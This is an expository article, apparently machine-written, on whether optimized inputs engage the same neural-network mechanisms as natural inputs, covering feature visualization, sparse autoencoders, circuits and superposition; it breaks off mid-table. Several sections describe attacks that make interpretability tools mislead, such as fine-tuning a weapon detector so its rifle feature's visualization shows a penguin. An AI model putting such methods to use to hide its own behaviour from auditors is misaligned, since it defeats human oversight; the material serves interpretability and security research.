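# Whether Optimized Inputs Engage the Same Mechanisms as Natural Inputs

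## What optimized inputs are and what sharing a mechanism means

An optimized input is a text or image that a search procedure builds through a series of small changes to make a chosen part of a neural network respond strongly or to make the network give a chosen output. Natural inputs are the photographs, sentences and code that fill the training data or that people submit in everyday use. Researchers build optimized inputs mostly to learn what some part of a network detects. If a search on one part of an image classifier produces a picture of dog fur, the obvious reading is that this part also detects dog fur in photographs.

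That reading holds only if the constructed picture and the photographs activate the part through the same computation, and the search doesn't favour that computation over any other that produces a high activation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) made this a requirement for image classifiers, saying that a good synthetic image should pass through the network "along a similar path" to natural ones. This requires defining what a path is and how similar two paths must be.

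### Units, features and circuits

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers made up of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is called ReLU, and the output is the unit's activation. In image networks, "unit" often means a whole channel, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image.

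Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks consist of ordinary units. Every component reads from a shared running set of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it, so an early component can influence any later one.

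A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a wheel. Units and features do not correspond one to one. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed a unit that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. The overlap lets one feature's signal leak into another's, which is called interference.

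To pull the overlapping features apart, researchers train a second, smaller model on the first one's activations. This sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations $h$ at one layer, converts them into a much longer list $z$ in which only a few entries are active at a time, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

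Here $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned parameters, $f$ and $g$ are simple functions, and training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry of $z$ is called an SAE latent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses "latent" rather than "feature" because researchers are still trying to establish whether these entries match features of the original model. One reason a match can fail is that a feature is too rare in the data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a set of bird photographs in which so few birds had purple underparts that the SAE never learned a latent for them.

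A circuit is the set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it functionally, as a small subset of the network's components and connections that recovers a large part of the full model's performance on a task. The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. Researchers run the network on an input and on an altered version that lacks the cue of interest, then repeat one of those runs with a single component's activation copied in from the other. If the output changes, the component matters. Ablation is a blunter method that removes or neutralizes a component, or part of the input, to see what depends on it.

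### How a search builds an input

Activation maximization is the search for the input that makes a chosen unit or feature respond most. For images, where people also call it feature visualization, the search starts from random noise, which probably activates the unit only weakly. Because the network is differentiable, the computer can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the activation would rise as each pixel became brighter. The computer then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient for the new image, and repeats. After enough rounds the noise has turned into a pattern.

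*SALVE* (2025) applies the method to SAE latents in an image network, with this objective:

$$\max_x \; \phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x)$$

The first term is the activation of latent $l$ on image $x$. The other two penalize large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues report that without some such restraint, the search produces noise and nonsensical fine-grained patterns that the network still responds to strongly. They describe these images as a kind of cheating, a way to activate neurons that does not occur in real life. So people have suspected that optimized inputs activate networks through different mechanisms for about as long as the technique has been popular.

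Text is harder to optimize because a token can't be changed by a small amount. The solution is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding table gives the same result as looking the token up, but the multiplication can be differentiated with respect to the vector. One backward pass then estimates, for every position in the prompt and every token in the vocabulary, how swapping in that token would change the target activation.

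The search uses the estimate only to choose which token replacements to test. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), it starts with random twelve-token prompts. In each of 300 rounds, it shortlists the 512 most promising tokens for each position, makes 32 variants of each prompt with one token replaced in each, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. The algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends the earlier Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) by maintaining eight prompts at once, each with a different penalty for unnatural wording.

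Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, checked the gradient estimate on SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The gradient's ranking of GCG's proposed swaps did little to predict which ones would raise the activation, though a disproportionate share of the large gains came from the top ranks. Runs from the same starting prompt also reached different activations, with a median spread equal to 20% of the strongest activation in the reference dataset. An optimized input is therefore a strong input that one search happened to reach. A different run or algorithm may reach another that works in a different way, and a failed search is only weak evidence that no strong input exists.

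### Why natural examples are not enough

The alternative is to run the model over a large body of text or images and keep the examples with the highest activations. This dataset search is simple, the examples it finds are natural by definition, and one pass over the data can cover thousands of units. But a network may contain a mechanism that ordinary data activate once in a billion tokens or never, and the search can miss it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour has a probability well below $1/n$, then $n$ random samples will almost always contain no case of it, so they can't be used to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

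Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model. The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Their search for text that activates it also found the misspelling "exmaple", which a dataset search would need a great deal of text to find, and combinations such as "i.e. for example", which activate the neuron more strongly than either phrase alone. For comparison, they scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. At equal levels of fluency, their search still found inputs with activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best natural examples.

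A more important use is finding, before a model is deployed, the contexts that make it misbehave. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) pursue this in *ContextBench* for cases where the tester knows the bad behaviour but has no example of what triggers it.

All these uses depend on the search going beyond the natural data, which also makes its results hard to interpret. Thompson and colleagues think one of their prompts, containing "example f.ie.", is most likely an attack on circuitry that responds to "example" and to "i.e.". If so, the parts are natural and only their combination is unusual. When the data contain no example of a feature, there is no natural mechanism to compare with, so we have to ask which mechanism a genuine example would use. That question is harder, and an answer for common features does not necessarily apply to it.

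### Four claims

"The optimized input works like the natural one" can mean at least four things:

- same output: the network ends with the same word or class;
- same activation: the target feature reaches a comparable level;
- same upstream route: the same components carry the signal from the input to the feature;
- same downstream effect: the active feature then changes later layers and the output in the same way.

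People run these together, and each can hold without the next.

An optimized input can produce the same output as a natural one without activating the same features. One task in Graham and colleagues' benchmark is a short story about a politician's healthcare plan, which experts find to be either "sound" or "rash". The search method, EPO, may rewrite one sentence in the middle to make "rash" more likely. A human editor would make the politician careless. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which made "rash" more likely through its medical meaning. Graham and colleagues infer this from the wording and not from the activations, but the sentence is hard to read any other way.

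Cardoso and colleagues argue that an attack on a model's output can succeed through many mechanisms, whereas a search aimed at one latent has the large advantage of "mechanistic specificity by construction". Such a search determines which latent is activated but not which earlier components activate it, because it maximizes only the latent's activation. Thompson and colleagues hope for algorithms that find a range of prompts activating one feature through different upstream circuitry, which makes sense only if several routes exist. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) collects evidence that they often do: several features can carry the same content, several pathways can converge on one output, and separate circuits with little overlap can each be enough for the same task.

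The same upstream route also doesn't guarantee the same downstream effect, because later layers read the whole residual stream, not only the target feature. If a prompt ends in an ordinary "for example" after ten tokens of gibberish, the neuron may fire in its usual way while the gibberish activates many other features that change the output. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found something comparable at a coarser scale: addition and multiple-choice science questions use largely the same attention heads and MLP blocks but produce different answers. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. With one of their two extraction methods, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks.

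The claims do not form a strict hierarchy, though. If later layers receive only the feature's activation, the route that produced it does not affect them. An optimized input that activates the feature through the wrong upstream route may therefore still be a good guide to what the feature does, even while it misleads about what the feature detects.

### A worked unit

Small numbers make the difference between activation and route easier to see. Take a unit with 51 inputs, each between 0 and 1. The input $a$ records whether a picture contains dog fur. The inputs $b_1$ to $b_{50}$ record fifty faint textures that have nothing to do with dogs and hardly ever occur together. The unit computes

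$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2a + 0.1(b_1 + \dots + b_{50}) - 1\big)$$

| Input | $a$ | $b_1 \dots b_{50}$ | Activation | Activation after removing $a$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1 | all 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Optimized | 0 | all 1 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Both together | 1 | all 1 | 6 | 4 | 33% |

The optimized picture contains no fur, yet it activates the unit four times as strongly as the photograph does. It uses a shortcut, meaning that it activates the unit without the property that activates it in natural inputs. Someone looking through photographs would be unlikely to notice this shortcut, because without fur, ten full-strength textures only cancel the bias, and the unit stays at zero until an eleventh appears.

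It is harder to say whether the picture with both ingredients uses the fur mechanism. Removing the fur lowers its activation by a third, and removing the textures lowers it by 5 out of 6, or 83%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because the bias subtracts 1 only once from the combined activation, and after either removal the remaining ingredient still offsets it. So there is no single correct way to divide the activation between the two ingredients, and a figure such as "33% shared" means little unless the reader knows what the experimenter removed.

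A search that can set all 51 inputs would also end at this mixture, because raising any of them raises the activation. The pure shortcut appears when the search can't raise $a$, for instance because $a$ depends on two tokens that must change at the same time. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the input to the first search makes it set $a$ twenty times as high as any one texture, though the unit is the same in all these cases.

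Sharing a mechanism is therefore a matter of degree, and even natural inputs do not share one completely. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four simple tasks, with different syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant also explained the model's behaviour on another. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. They also showed that a circuit extracted from a mixture of two tasks can account well for both while combining parts of two separate mechanisms. Finding one circuit that explains a pool of optimized and natural inputs would therefore be weak evidence that the two kinds of input share a mechanism.

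Whether two inputs share a mechanism also depends on the size of the components being compared. Li and Subramani measured how much of the circuit for a single input consists of parts that recur in the circuits for at least half of the inputs for the same task. The median was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% for individual neurons. An optimized input that shares few neurons with a natural one may therefore differ from it no more than another natural input would. Circuits with different wiring may also still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, yet a core common to most of them recovered at least 99% of the performance in every model but the smallest, and the internal representations were interchangeable. These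 are small models and narrow tasks, but the results suggest that optimized and natural inputs should be compared at the same level of detail as natural inputs are compared with each other, and that testing whether one computation can replace the other should come before counting shared parts.

Several kinds of evidence bear on which of the three pictures in the table real searches tend to produce: mathematical proofs and deliberately altered networks, small models of superposition, measures of how unnatural the inputs are, comparisons of activations, comparisons with natural examples, tests of transfer to other models and tasks, causal tests that remove tokens or components, and models in which researchers planted the trigger.

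## What proofs and deliberately altered networks show

The toy unit with fifty textures has a shortcut because its weights were chosen to give it one. Geirhos and colleagues did something similar to real image classifiers, altering them so that photographs and optimized images activate the same unit through different components. They then proved that one can infer little about a unit from the input that activates it most. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on the relevant test data.

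### A circuit with two branches

One experiment started with Inception-V1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each unit in the network's last layer stands for one class. F is the unit for feathers, and D is the unit for donuts. The goal was to build a new unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut.

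Three more units make this possible. E is a small separate classifier that reads the image and outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from a visualization search. B and C act as gates:

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is at least as large as any activation that D or F can reach. With $k = 100$ and some made-up activations, the circuit works like this:

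| Unit | Role | Photograph of a feather | Image during a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | responds to donuts | 1 | 5 |
| F | responds to feathers | 8 | 2 |
| E | natural image or not | 1 | 0 |
| B | passes D on if E is 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | passes F on if E is 1 | 8 | 0 |
| A | adds B and C | 8 | 5 |

During the search, C is at zero and far below its threshold. Making the image slightly more feathery raises F but leaves C at zero, so the gradient of A doesn't push the image towards feathers, and the search climbs towards a donut.

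This works only if E is right at every step, from the initial noise to the finished pattern. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on 1,281,167 photographs and 472,500 images from visualization runs, 15 snapshots per run. E classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. The task is easy because the image doesn't look like a photograph at any stage of the search.

They then copied the circuit to every unit in the last layer and shifted all the visualizations by 100 places, so that each unit displayed another class's picture. They also replaced D with a single large filter whose weights contained the Mona Lisa, and the search produced the Mona Lisa. Altering the whole last layer lowered ImageNet top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is right, from 69.146% to 68.744%, which they attribute to E's occasional mistakes. On NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside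 the ImageNet classes, the altered network made the same prediction as the original in 98.62% of cases.

The two upstream routes are more separate in the Mona Lisa version than in the donut version. The donut and feather units both take input from the same earlier layers of Inception-V1, whereas the Mona Lisa filter takes the image directly as input and shares nothing with the feather route until A.

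Geirhos and colleagues also give a general condition for such a circuit. If the natural images and the images that a search passes through never overlap, there is a neural network that behaves like F on the natural images and like D on the search's images. A second mechanism is possible because the optimized images are unnatural. If they were indistinguishable from photographs, E could not separate the two.

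### Units that stay silent on photographs

The second method uses only the level of activation, with no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. Suppose a filter's activation never exceeds 10 on any photograph, but optimization can raise it to 40. An added filter with a similar response and a bias of −10 outputs zero on every photograph and up to 30 during optimization.

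Geirhos and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50, another widely used classifier. They replaced a unit's output $y$ with $y + \Delta y$, where

$$\Delta y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(x,\ \alpha\Theta + \beta\,\Delta\Theta^{\perp}) + b\big)$$

Here Conv applies a filter to the image or to the previous layer's output, $\Theta$ holds the unit's original filter weights, and $\Delta\Theta^{\perp}$ is a set of weights at right angles to them. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the mixture, and the negative bias $b$ keeps $\Delta y$ at zero for natural images. The search first increases the original filter's response. Once the activation exceeds the natural range, $\Delta y$ becomes nonzero, and $\Delta\Theta^{\perp}$ steers the image towards a picture the attacker chose.

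All 512 units in one layer ended up with nearly identical visualizations, and ImageNet accuracy did not change. On 10,000 new photographs of the same classes, every prediction stayed the same.

The method depends on the gap between natural and optimized activations, which varies between networks. In a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to pixels, the gap was narrower, and for some units a few photographs produced slightly higher activations than the visualizations did. The attack still worked after Geirhos and colleagues set the threshold using the 99th percentile of natural activations instead of the maximum, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%. They concede that stopping the search at a moderate activation might avoid the added units, although an attacker could then adapt.

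Even in an unaltered ResNet-50, optimized inputs drive units to activation levels that training images don't reach. Training puts little direct constraint on what the units do at those levels. Optimized inputs could therefore engage a different mechanism from natural ones, but the difference in activation doesn't show that they do.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Could a better search solve the problem? Geirhos and colleagues answer by assuming a perfect one. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The perfect search returns

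$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max}),$$

which are the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, and those two activations. A viewer then applies some rule $P$ to predict $f(x)$ for every other image $x$. One rule needs no insight at all: always guess the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and the error never exceeds half the range.

By their main theorem, no rule is guaranteed to do better for several broad classes of function. For every rule $P$ and every $f$ in the class, the class contains another function $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

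$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - P(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof is easy to picture with a single input number between 0 and 1. Let the minimum be 0, at $x = 0$, and the maximum 1, at $x = 1$. One function stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises in a straight line to 1. Another rises to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. The extremes are the same, but at $x = 0.5$ one function is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction there misses at least one of them by 0.5 or more. (The flat stretches reach an extreme at many points at once. Tilting them very slightly removes the ties and keeps almost the whole gap.)

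Both functions are increasing and piecewise linear, and a ReLU network can compute either exactly, so the example applies to several classes of function. It also applies to trained networks. If each label is 1 with probability $f(x)$ and 0 otherwise, a network that computes $f$ has the lowest expected error, so each of the two functions is the correct solution to some training problem.

| What the viewer knows about $f$ | Can they predict $f(x)$? | Can they tell whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
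|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | Not in general | Only if $L$ is small |
| It consists of straight (affine) pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic (only rises or only falls) | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
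| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on the slope helps when it is tight enough. A function that rises from 0 to 1 across the whole interval with a slope of at most 1 must be a straight line, but a limit of 2 allows both functions in the picture. Convexity rules out the function that rises early and then levels off, but still allows the straight line and the function that stays flat for the first half. Those two differ by 0.5 at the midpoint, so the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter.

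An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant. Its minimum and maximum determine it when it has one input, but not always when it has two. Suppose a perfect search finds the minimum at (0, 1) and the maximum at (1, 0). Both $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ fit, but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. A unit computing $x_1$ detects the first property and a unit computing $1 - x_2$ detects the absence of the second, yet the search returns the same two images for both.

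Geirhos and colleagues note that penalizing large inputs during the search helps in the affine case, because the best input is then proportional to the weights, as it was for the toy unit with fifty textures.

### From guarantees to trained networks

The "no" entries mean that for nearly every function there is a second one that the viewer can't distinguish from it and would predict badly. They do not mean that viewers will usually be wrong. In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2021), people looked at a unit's visualizations, then chose which of two photographs activated it strongly, and did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues respond that for every function on which a viewer guesses correctly, there is another on which the same guess fails, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which one the viewer is looking at.

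This is true, but it matters in practice only if training produces the misleading functions reasonably often, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that networks could easily learn, but that doesn't show networks often learn them. The fooling circuit was built deliberately, so it doesn't show how often training produces such circuits either. For evidence about unaltered networks, Geirhos and colleagues separately compared the activations caused by photographs and visualizations.

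The theorems also cover every possible image, including pure static, and measure the error at the worst one. Using the worst-case error matters less than it seems, because in the one-dimensional picture the two functions differ by 0.5 on average over the interval, so a prediction shared by both must be off by at least 0.25 on average for one of them. Including every image matters more, because photographs are a tiny part of the space of images, and a rule could fail over most of that space while working well on photographs.

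*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, models how a feature's activation changes the distribution of natural images. It seeks the smallest such change as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In its analysis, earlier methods tend to produce pictures that either stray from natural images or don't activate the feature. Requiring pictures to look natural and activate the feature would leave much less room for E, though a natural-looking picture could still produce a high activation by an unusual route through the network.

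The theorems suggest that if a small limit on slope helps, visualizations should be harder to falsify in networks that respond more smoothly to small changes. Adversarial training tends to produce such networks, but whatever smoothness it added to the ResNet-50 was not enough to stop the silent units from working. E, trained on images from the ordinary Inception-V1, still recognized the ResNet-50's visualizations with 99.19% accuracy.

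The other prediction is that units closer to affine should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 Inception-V1 units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could use the visualizations. For each unit, they started searches from 20 strongly activating photographs and recorded how sharply the gradient turned from step to step. Units whose gradient turned less at the start were easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and the search path's distance from a straight line had no relationship with interpretability (0.02). They call the result preliminary, which seems right.

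### When natural examples are manipulated too

The fooling circuit and the silent units both add parts to the network. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues point out in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that anyone with the weights can notice a filter the size of the whole image. Their attack fine-tunes the existing weights without changing the architecture. It reshapes the unit's activation along a "tunnel" from the noise where searches start to a target image. Inside the tunnel, the gradient at an image $q$ is $\gamma(q_t - q)$, which points at the target $q_t$, so each search step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta\gamma$. If $\eta\gamma$ is 0.1, about half a percent of the distance remains after fifty steps. A second term in the training objective keeps the network's activations on natural images close to their original values.

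The proof covers plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked against searches with the usual constraints. In ResNet-50, it made the visualization of the wolf spider unit show the eyes and spotted coat of a Dalmatian. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other classes perfectly. Among classifiers of different sizes trained on small images, the attack reduced accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest models and by 2 to 5 in the widest.

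Bareeva and colleagues then trained a weapon detector to label assault rifles as harmless. A visualization of its assault-rifle feature would have exposed this. After the attack, the visualization resembled a penguin, but the feature still picked out rifles perfectly.

Looking at natural examples exposes this attack. The photographs that most activated the rifle feature were largely the same before and after the attack, and the top 100 contained no penguins. But they stayed the same because the training objective included a term to preserve them, which another attacker could leave out.

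Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, had already fine-tuned image networks to change which natural images activate a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues describe a simpler way to do this with silent units. Lowering the threshold to the 95th percentile of natural activations makes the top photographs misleading, while the unit behaves normally on the other 95%. Photographs from the middle of the unit's range would still show its usual behaviour, but people who inspect natural examples often look only at the top ones.

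In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) changed both the synthetic visualizations of a network's channels and the photographs that activate those channels most. Their method, ProxPulse, fine-tunes a network to respond strongly to everything within a small distance of two chosen images while keeping its final outputs close to the original ones. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, most channels ended up with the same synthetic visualizations and the same top photographs. Accuracy fell from 56.52% to 56.0%. The journal version (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026) reports a loss of under one percentage point for networks up to the size of ResNet-152.

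ProxPulse may not always leave the mechanism intact when it alters the explanation. In the fifth layer, the channels ranked natural images in much the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.746. In the fourth, the correlation was −0.276, so those channels had changed what they respond to, and the new top photographs may describe them correctly. Bareeva and colleagues raise this concern because ProxPulse preserves only the network's outputs, not its internal activations. When they applied it to the wolf-spider unit, accuracy dropped to 69.03% or 58.51%, depending on the setting, and the visualization did not resemble the target. ProxPulse is a rival to their own method, and they tested it on an output unit instead of a whole intermediate layer, so the comparison doesn't overturn the AlexNet result.

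Natural examples are therefore not a safe fallback when the model's supplier might have manipulated it. They remain useful for untampered models, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining visualizations with natural examples.

Circuits were less affected at first. Nanfack and colleagues extracted the circuit for a channel by keeping the earlier filters with the highest estimated effect on it. After ProxPulse, at least half of the channels displayed in each earlier layer of the circuit remained. When they kept only 30% of the parameters, a visualization similar to the original replaced the false one, which suggests that the attack's changes were in weak connections that pruning removes.

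Nanfack and colleagues then designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, to lower the scores of the filters that had originally ranked highest while preserving the channel's visualization. In the 2026 version, they report that the correlation between the old and new scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6 and that the channel kept its function. Attacking thirty circuits together worked less well in the 2024 experiments, where one of the two circuits they illustrate barely changed.

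When fine-tuning changes the ranking, the computation may have moved to other filters, in which case the new circuit is accurate, or it may have stayed the same while the scores became misleading. The scores are estimates from gradients and can't distinguish these cases, which would require disabling the old and new filters in turn and measuring the effect on the channel.

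## How superposition could create shortcuts: theory and small models

Geirhos and colleagues gave a network a second mechanism by adding units, and Bareeva and colleagues did so by fine-tuning a network's weights. Superposition could give an ordinary network shortcuts without such changes, because interference from enough overlapping features can affect later layers much as the target feature does.

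### How overlaps add up

Suppose a layer represents each feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and an input activates that feature with strength $a_i$. The layer's activations are then $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. A later unit can measure feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Here $a_j$ is the feature's true strength and the sum is interference, which is zero if all the directions are at right angles. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points out that the sum stays small for natural inputs because they activate few features at a time, but an attacker can combine features that never occur together in natural data.

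For example, with 10,000 random feature directions in 1,000 dimensions, the overlap $v_j \cdot v_i$ between two directions can be positive or negative, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. If feature $j$ is absent and twenty other features, picked at random, are active at strength 1, their overlaps mostly cancel and leave a spurious signal of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.03 \approx 0.14$. If the active features are instead the twenty with the largest positive overlaps, those overlaps average about 0.10 each. They add up to about 2.0, twice the signal that feature $j$ itself would produce at strength 1.

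A bias usually keeps a random mixture of features from activating a unit, but it doesn't stop a mixture chosen to activate it. With a bias of −0.5, a random set of twenty features would activate the unit about once in 5,000 inputs. A random set would match the true feature's signal about once in a trillion, so a search through natural text would almost certainly never find one that did.

The estimate assumes that one input can activate all twenty features at full strength, which may be impossible if they represent twenty unrelated subjects. It also ignores the small overlaps among the features, which arise because each one overlaps positively with $v_j$. These overlaps would raise each feature's measured activation from 1 to about 1.2.

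In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that training small models tends to place features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. Ordinary combinations of features should therefore interfere less than random ones. The troublesome overlaps should be mostly between features that seldom appear in the same input, so natural examples would rarely reveal them.

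A search can use the feature and the shortcut together. Suppose it can set the strengths of all 10,000 features, with none below zero and their squares summing to 1. The signal is largest when each feature with a positive overlap with $v_j$ is set in proportion to that overlap, and the rest are set to zero. The total signal is then about 2.4, compared with 1 when only the true feature is active, and five-sixths of it comes from interference. A real network's biases would probably remove many of these faint activations, but the result is the same kind of mixture of true signal and interference that the toy unit with fifty textures produced.

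### Patterns that people can't see

Most of the evidence on interference comes from adversarial examples. These are optimized inputs made by starting from a natural input, usually a photograph, and searching for a change too small for people to notice that still changes the network's answer.

In an older explanation, the search doesn't use a shortcut. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

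"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the small changes that fool a classifier contain patterns useful for classifying ordinary photographs. For each training photograph, the researchers picked another class at random, altered the photograph slightly until a standard classifier put it in that class, and gave it that label. A dog altered to register as a cat was labelled "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone. On unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%.

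A little of that accuracy could come from robust features that the alteration shifted towards the new label. In a harder version, all dogs were given one wrong label, all cats another, and so on, so everything a person could see pointed to the wrong class. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. The invisible changes must have carried patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

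If optimized inputs usually work that way, they take an upstream route that natural images also take, and it only looks like a shortcut because people recognize the class by other means. The explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed, from which a new classifier learns nothing useful.

The two accounts make different predictions, though less different than one would like:

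| | Interference between features | Useful patterns that people can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another network | Works if the other network's features overlap in similar ways | Works if the other network learned the same patterns |
| Natural data | The combination is rare and need not predict the label | The pattern is common and predicts the label |
| Training on attacked inputs | Reduces harmful overlap by dropping or rearranging features | Stops the network using brittle patterns |

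The row on natural data best distinguishes the two accounts, and the relabelling experiment there favours useful patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference can also explain that result, because attacks combine individually useful features. They don't test this. Their explanation would require real members of the target class to contain some of those features, which would make the two accounts nearly the same.

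Researchers still disagree about where the brittleness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data. They filtered a training set to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained classifier (one trained on attacked images), and ordinary training on the filtered set produced a fairly robust classifier. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how the network represents features. In their view, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and brittle in one that doesn't.

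### Small models with known features

Elhage and colleagues ran the first test in 2022. Their model compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs it. Without superposition, the reconstruction of the first feature depends on the inputs with weights $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, the weights are more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, and an attacker can use every $\epsilon$. The model's vulnerability to small attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

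Gorton and Lewis extended this to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data of varying sparsity, since sparser data lead to more superposition, and attacked each with changes 10% as large as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs being attacked, which complicates the comparison. They think this would, if anything, make the effect look smaller, because an attack can act through fewer units when fewer features are active.

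Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which every input has a correct answer, because a poor reconstruction does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Each input contains some amount of evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the network must name the class with the most. The network first compresses the evidence into $m < k$ dimensions. An attack counts only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

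Two arrangements of three classes that they describe show how such an attack works. In both, class 1 points along $(1, 0)$ and class 2 along $(0, 1)$. Class 3 points along $(0.71, 0.71)$ in one and $(0.71, -0.71)$ in the other. Suppose an input contains 1 unit of evidence for class 2, 0.8 for class 3 and none for class 1. The network adds up the directions, weighted by the evidence, and scores each class by its dot product with the total:

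| Direction of class 3 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Score for class 3 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
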